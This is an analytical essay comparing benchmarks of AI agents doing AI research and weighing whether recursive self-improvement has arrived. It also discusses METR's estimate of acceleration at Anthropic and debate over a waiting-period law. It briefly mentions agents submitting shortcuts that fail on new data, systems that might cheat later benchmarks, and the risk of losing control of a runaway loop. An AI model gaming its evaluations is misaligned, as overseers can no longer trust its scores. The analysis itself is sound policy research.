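The standard is also higher than what a typical researcher achieves, because SDPO is a published success and the many projects that fail usually go unpublished. If only one in five human projects with the same budget produced a gain as large as SDPO's, most human teams would also fail InnovationEval. Epoch AI could measure the human success rate by giving the same baseline and budget to several teams that had not read the paper, though that would be expensive.

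### The tests side by side

| Test | What is tested | Budget per attempt | Reference point | Human comparison | Best current score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSI Bench | 45 problems in building language models | Up to 12 H100-hours | Baseline and theoretical best | None published | 29.7 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| RE-Bench | 7 research-engineering tasks | 8 hours for the experts, on 1 to 6 H100s | Starting and reference solutions | 61 experts on the same tasks | 97% success rate (Claude Opus 4.6) |
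| Vals RSI Index | 4 tasks in building language models | 12 to 30 hours | Existing results, set at 0.5 | Published research and human agreement | 0.38 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenRSI Index (preview) | Large-scale model development | 5,815 to 20,864 H100-hours | Existing human recipes | The same recipes | No scores yet |
| FrontierML (Induction Labs) | 21 machine-learning tasks | 12 hours and $10 to $200 | Hidden tests | None reported | At least 58.8 (Claude Opus 5.5 with $200) |
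| FrontierML (Synthetic Sciences) | 25 open research problems | 12 hours with H100 access | Hidden evaluation | None reported | 0.523 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| InnovationEval | Inventing a post-training technique | 3,000 processor-hours | The gain from SDPO | One published human discovery | 15% of that gain (GPT-5.6 Sol, without knowledge of SDPO) |

The tests produce fairly similar rankings. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra finished in that order on RSI Bench, the Vals RSI Index and Synthetic Sciences' FrontierML. The differences on RSI Bench alone were small enough to be luck, but if each test had ranked the three models at random, the chance of both other tests matching RSI Bench's order would be only 1 in 36.

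They also all show that agents can often improve a working solution, mainly by combining and tuning known techniques. Agents do worse when they have to invent a new method or judge what is worth measuring. These abilities can change quickly, as the RE-Bench results show for well-defined engineering. Owen and Bye write that recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have.

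The percentages themselves can't be compared, partly because the tests use different formulas. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 raised accuracy on Vals AI's post-training task from 35.4% to 44.5%, against a reference of 59.4%. Each of these ways of scoring gives that single result a different number:

| Way of scoring | Score for the same result |
|---|---|
| Vals AI's logarithmic scale, multiplied by 100 | 35 |
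| RSI Bench's share of the gap to a perfect score | 14 |
| Share of the reference's gain, as in InnovationEval | 38 |
| Success or failure, if success means matching the reference | 0 |

Even if every test used the same formula, their scores would not be directly comparable, because the tasks, baselines and budgets also differ. If Vals AI scored its four tasks by the share of the gap closed, Claude Fable 5.2 would average about 52, compared with the 27.4 it scored on RSI Bench.

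## Whether the scores show that self-improvement has not arrived

Yi and Gosai's conclusion that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet" rests on a short argument:

1. Recursive self-improvement requires agents that are proficient at tasks like those in RSI Bench.
2. Today's agents are not proficient at them.
3. Recursive self-improvement is therefore not here yet.

If both premises are true, so is the conclusion. But Yi and Gosai only hypothesize that self-improvement requires proficiency at these tasks, and they don't claim that proficiency is sufficient. They hypothesize this because the tasks come from language-model research, which is the process a self-improving system would have to improve.

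### What would have to arrive

People mean very different things by self-improvement. Two METR researchers found in a 2026 research note that some writers count any feedback in which a model's abilities help improve models, while others require feedback strong enough to make progress faster than exponential, or a process that runs entirely without people.

On the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement arrived years ago. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data and to make the calculations on their chips more efficient (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

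Yi and Gosai define RSI as "AI systems improving the process that builds them", which is close to the loosest definition. An agent that finds a better post-training method would meet it, and they report that agents make real progress on post-training. Their argument that self-improvement has not arrived is much stronger under the strictest definition, a loop in which AI systems build their successors without people.

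That reading of the conclusion is hardly controversial. Amodei says that AI isn't yet capable of "full RSI". Anthropic agrees, but warns that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. It is harder to judge how much the RSI Bench scores add to what developers already say.

### Whether a loop needs every skill

Agents do fairly well at infrastructure and post-training, so a self-improvement loop might work through those areas without agents improving pre-training methods. If agents make a training program twice as fast, the laboratory can train on twice as much data with the same processors, and the resulting model may be better at speeding up the next program.

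Such a loop would probably reach a limit. If a program already uses 60% of a processor's capacity, using all of it would make the program only 1.67 times as fast. For further speedups, agents would have to reduce the amount of calculation, which would require research on training methods and architectures.

A weak stage also limits how much the strong ones can speed up a project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes half the work ten times faster but leaves the other half unchanged. The project now takes 5 + 50 = 55 days, which is about 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take 50 days, so it could never be more than twice as fast without improvement in the other half.

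This calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before, but researchers can do more of whatever work has become easier. If code takes almost no effort to write, they can write a simulation that rules out bad ideas before anyone spends a week on an experiment.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's code figures to estimate how much room there is for such substitution (Kwa 2026). Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. If the other half were a strict bottleneck, code output could at most double, because each piece of code would need a fixed amount of other work. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code, so either the bottleneck is less strict or much of the new code is padding.

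Kwa's model has a simple formula:

overall speed-up = [b × s^(σ − 1) + (1 − b)]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

Here b is the share of time that the accelerated work took before AI, s is how much faster AI makes it, and σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. A σ of 0 means no replacement is possible, as in the 100-day project. When σ is 1, a standard assumption in economics, the formula becomes s^b. Kwa argues that σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would imply that AI makes coding more than 23 times faster or that Anthropic's researchers now spend hardly any time coding.

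The table applies the formula to a case where AI speeds up half the work.

| Speed-up of half the work | Overall, no replacement (σ = 0) | Overall, Kwa's lower bound (σ = 0.5) | Overall, standard assumption (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | No limit |

The bottleneck matters less at modest speed-ups than at large ones. A laboratory whose agents double the speed of half its work gains about the same in all three cases. An intelligence explosion would need much larger speed-ups, and the gain from those depends heavily on σ.

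Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, but others at METR disagree. AI may write longer code for the same job. If its code were 1.83 times as long, the real increase in output would be 4.4 times, and researchers would be roughly twice as productive under Kwa's more cautious model. Pre-training may also be a stricter bottleneck than the non-coding half of a researcher's day, because clever post-training can only partly make up for a model having learned little in pre-training.

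People could also supply what agents lack. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a set of feedback loops. The strength of each loop is the product of its elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when the quantity before it in the loop changes by 1%. Suppose a model that is 10% more capable makes research 8% more productive, and research that is 10% more productive makes the next model 5% more capable. The product is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so each gain leads to another 40% as large. An explosion, in which each gain leads to a larger one, would need a product above 1.

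This calculation does not require the agents to work alone. A laboratory could have a product above 1 while people still designed its pre-training, if AI made those people productive enough. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, but appear to be getting stronger.

A laboratory also may not need agents that do well on average. If an agent makes a valuable discovery in 2% of its attempts, a laboratory that runs 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one. At RSI Bench's largest budget, 100 attempts would take 1,200 H100-hours, which is very little for a leading developer. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic already have thousands of agents working at the same time. The laboratory would still need a reliable way to pick out the discovery from the other submissions, some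 of which would look good only by chance.

Scale's hypothesis is therefore plausible for a loop without people, because AI systems would have to do the pre-training research themselves. It is much less certain for a loop in which people do the work that AI systems can't, and that kind of loop could also make AI progress much faster.

### What score would count as proficient

Yi and Gosai don't say what score would show that self-improvement has arrived. GPT-6.2 Astra's 29.7 looks low beside 100 partly because 100 is unreachable on some tasks and reviewers rejected tasks that leading models found easy. Astra would have made 74% of the possible progress if the best achievable average were 40, and 33% if it were 90.

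A sensible standard would be the score of experienced researchers given the same tasks and budget. It would have to apply to each area separately, because an agent that beat the researchers at building harnesses but failed at pre-training could still have a respectable average. Scale has published no human scores, so nobody can apply this standard yet.

Anthropic's account of its own models gives some reason to think that people might not do much better on these tasks. Anthropic writes that Claude can "already match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment" but remains much worse at using judgement to choose goals. RSI Bench falls between these two kinds of work, because the task's author chooses the goal and the agent decides which experiments to run. An expert given 12 H100-hours and an unfamiliar, well-tuned baseline might also close only a third of the gap.

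Matching an expert may be too high a standard, because agents can be much cheaper. If an agent finds half as large an improvement as an expert would, but a laboratory can run 50 agents for the expert's salary, the agents might contribute more in total. They would have to find different improvements that can be combined, though, and 50 copies of the same model may well all find the same one.

The premise that agents aren't proficient is probably true anyway, and the best evidence for it is how they fail. An agent that stops with most of its budget unused, or submits a shortcut that doesn't carry over to new data, is a poor independent researcher whatever the theoretical best score is. Epoch AI's InnovationEval also supports the premise, since agents struggled there with far larger budgets. The 29.7% figure is weaker evidence because, without a human score for comparison, it could be consistent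 with agents being proficient or not.

### Why a high score would not prove it

Suppose a future agent scores 80. People would still have chosen the problems, written the baselines and decided how to measure success. The agent would also have solved 45 separate problems, and improvements that work separately don't always work together. For instance, an optimizer discovered in one attempt might lose its benefit when combined with a new architecture from another.

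The larger gap is that RSI Bench never builds the improved model and has it work on the next improvement. An agent might find a post-training method that makes models much better at customer service but no better at research. The agent would score high, but a successor trained with that method would be no better at making the next improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing narrow from broad capabilities. AI systems might get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work. This could easily happen if developers trained their models on tasks like those in RSI Bench. Scores would then rise faster than the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

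*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a criterion that avoids much of this problem. A system produces "recursive gain" if the successor it helps build is better at the next round of improvement, because it either needs less work for a similar gain or gets more from the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires this to continue from one system to the next.

RSI Bench could supply part of the evidence on whether self-improvement has arrived. Scale could have an open-weight model improve its own post-training, then run the original and the new version on the same 45 tasks with the same budgets. If the new version scored higher, it would do the next round of post-training, and the process would repeat. Scores of 10, 14, 19 and 25 would suggest that each version was improving on the last, while 10, 12, 12 and 12 would suggest that progress had stalled after one round.

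Using the same tasks each time would matter, because research problems tend to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. A better researcher might make slower progress because it starts from a better model. Schmid adds that later rounds need a harder standard that the system still can't cheat. Scale would therefore need to reserve some tasks for measurement and keep them out of the self-improvement loop.

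The existing scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra can't replace this experiment because they don't show how much of the later model's improvement came from the earlier model and how much from OpenAI's staff.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that question for one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

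The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose after October 2025 with how quickly it had risen since March 2024.

| Estimate | Pace after October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
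| Estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI raised the pace from about 1.2 to 1.9 times the earlier rate on the main estimate, but only from about 1.1 to 1.4 times on the estimate that includes other developers' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

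Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster. Publishing it might not have settled the question, since METR says much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic also had a financial interest in appearing to make fast progress. Salvaggio notes that its shares were due to begin trading two weeks after the report came out.

If the estimate is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted version.

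AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If the two have contributed equally, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress, because compute would still be growing at its old rate. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times as much labour, because the pace rises with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises the estimate to about 10 because new methods get harder to find. Using different assumptions, Kwa had calculated in July that speeding up researchers about 3.5 times would double overall progress.

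### How weak agents can speed up a laboratory

Agents could score low on RSI Bench and still make Anthropic much faster, mainly because people and agents can divide the work. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas, each of which would take two weeks to program. If an agent can program one in a day, the researcher can test all ten in the time that one used to take. The researcher still comes up with the ideas and decides which results matter. On RSI Bench, the agent has to do those things too, and Anthropic's own account of Claude's weaknesses suggests that they are the harder part.

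Small improvements also add up. If each of 20 changes cuts the computing needed to train a model by 3%, together they cut it by 46%. On a task where the theoretical best was zero computing, each change would score only 3. A company with thousands of agents and large computing clusters can collect many of these gains, while an agent on RSI Bench has to produce one impressive result alone in a few hours.

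The speed-up at Anthropic may also be smaller for messier work, since much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, as Lorica points out. METR's figure is compatible with the RSI Bench results because it measures how fast a company's models improve with people in charge, while RSI Bench measures what agents achieve without them.

For the same reason, METR's findings don't show that full recursive self-improvement has arrived. They do show that AI may change the pace of a laboratory's research before agents become proficient. It would be wrong to conclude from the RSI Bench result that AI isn't yet speeding up AI development.

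### Whether Amodei's warning was premature

In late November 2026, shortly before Scale released RSI Bench, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for a law on the most advanced AI. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. He opposes a general pause.

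凤凰网科技, summarizing WIRED's report, wrote that the RSI Bench results suggest the warning may be premature, since even the best models seem to lack the abilities to start such a loop. It added that these weaknesses may not last long, because the leading laboratories are increasingly trying to automate their own research.

There is a reasonable case for the "premature" reading. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a rule that delayed such cures by a few months to prevent something still 20 years away would do a lot of harm for little benefit.

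Earlier warnings also give some reason for caution. Lambert recalls that the main risks debated in AI safety in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast, and argues that exaggerated timelines are themselves harmful. Lawmakers who act on a false alarm may be slower to act on a real one. They may also write a poor rule if they don't yet know what a dangerous self-improvement loop would look like. For example, a company might get around a rule about "significantly greater capabilities" by releasing many slightly better models to its own researchers.

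But the benchmark result doesn't contradict Amodei, who says himself that AI can't yet do this. He thinks it may be able to in the near future and wants the limit in place beforehand, so evidence that AI can't do it now is a poor argument against the limit. To show that the warning was premature, critics would need evidence that the capability is still far away, and one set of scores from December 2026 can't provide it.

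Several people who have studied the question think self-improvement could be close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's findings to mean that full RSI could be less than a year away if the trend continued. METR is more cautious in its July note. Shortages of data, computing or experiments might end an acceleration early, but METR found no overwhelming evidence for any of these and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

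Anthropic may also have passed one of its own warning signs. Its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly causing the speedup. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

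The case for acting early depends partly on how long preparation takes. If a legislature needed 18 months to pass a law and set up an agency, and agents could run the full loop in 12 months, waiting for proof would mean acting at least six months too late. Acting too late would also be a worse mistake than acting too early, because lawmakers can repeal an unnecessary waiting period but may not be able to undo the loss of control over an AI system.

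Suppose a year of unnecessary waiting periods does society 1 unit of harm, and a runaway loop does 50. If the rule always prevented a runaway loop, it would be worth having in any year when the chance of a loop was above 2%. If the rule worked only one time in ten, the chance would have to be above 20%. The argument for acting early is therefore much weaker if the rule rarely works.

Several critics think it wouldn't. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain from slowing down. The delay was small because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

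Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That estimate assumes the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model, which favours a longer delay. The two estimates come from the same group's modelling, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

Anthropic has itself promised a shorter wait of 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Gould and Bostock put the resulting delay at 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. These critics accept Amodei's warning but think his remedy is too weak. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown.

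A waiting period could still be useful for finding out what a new model can do. RSI Bench results come from models that developers have already made available to Scale, while the proposed rule concerns models that a company has just finished training and may not have shown to outsiders. A full set of 135 attempts takes at most 1,620 H100-hours, or less than a day on 100 H100s. Independent evaluators could easily run the benchmark within 60 days, or even 14, before the company used the model to develop its successor.
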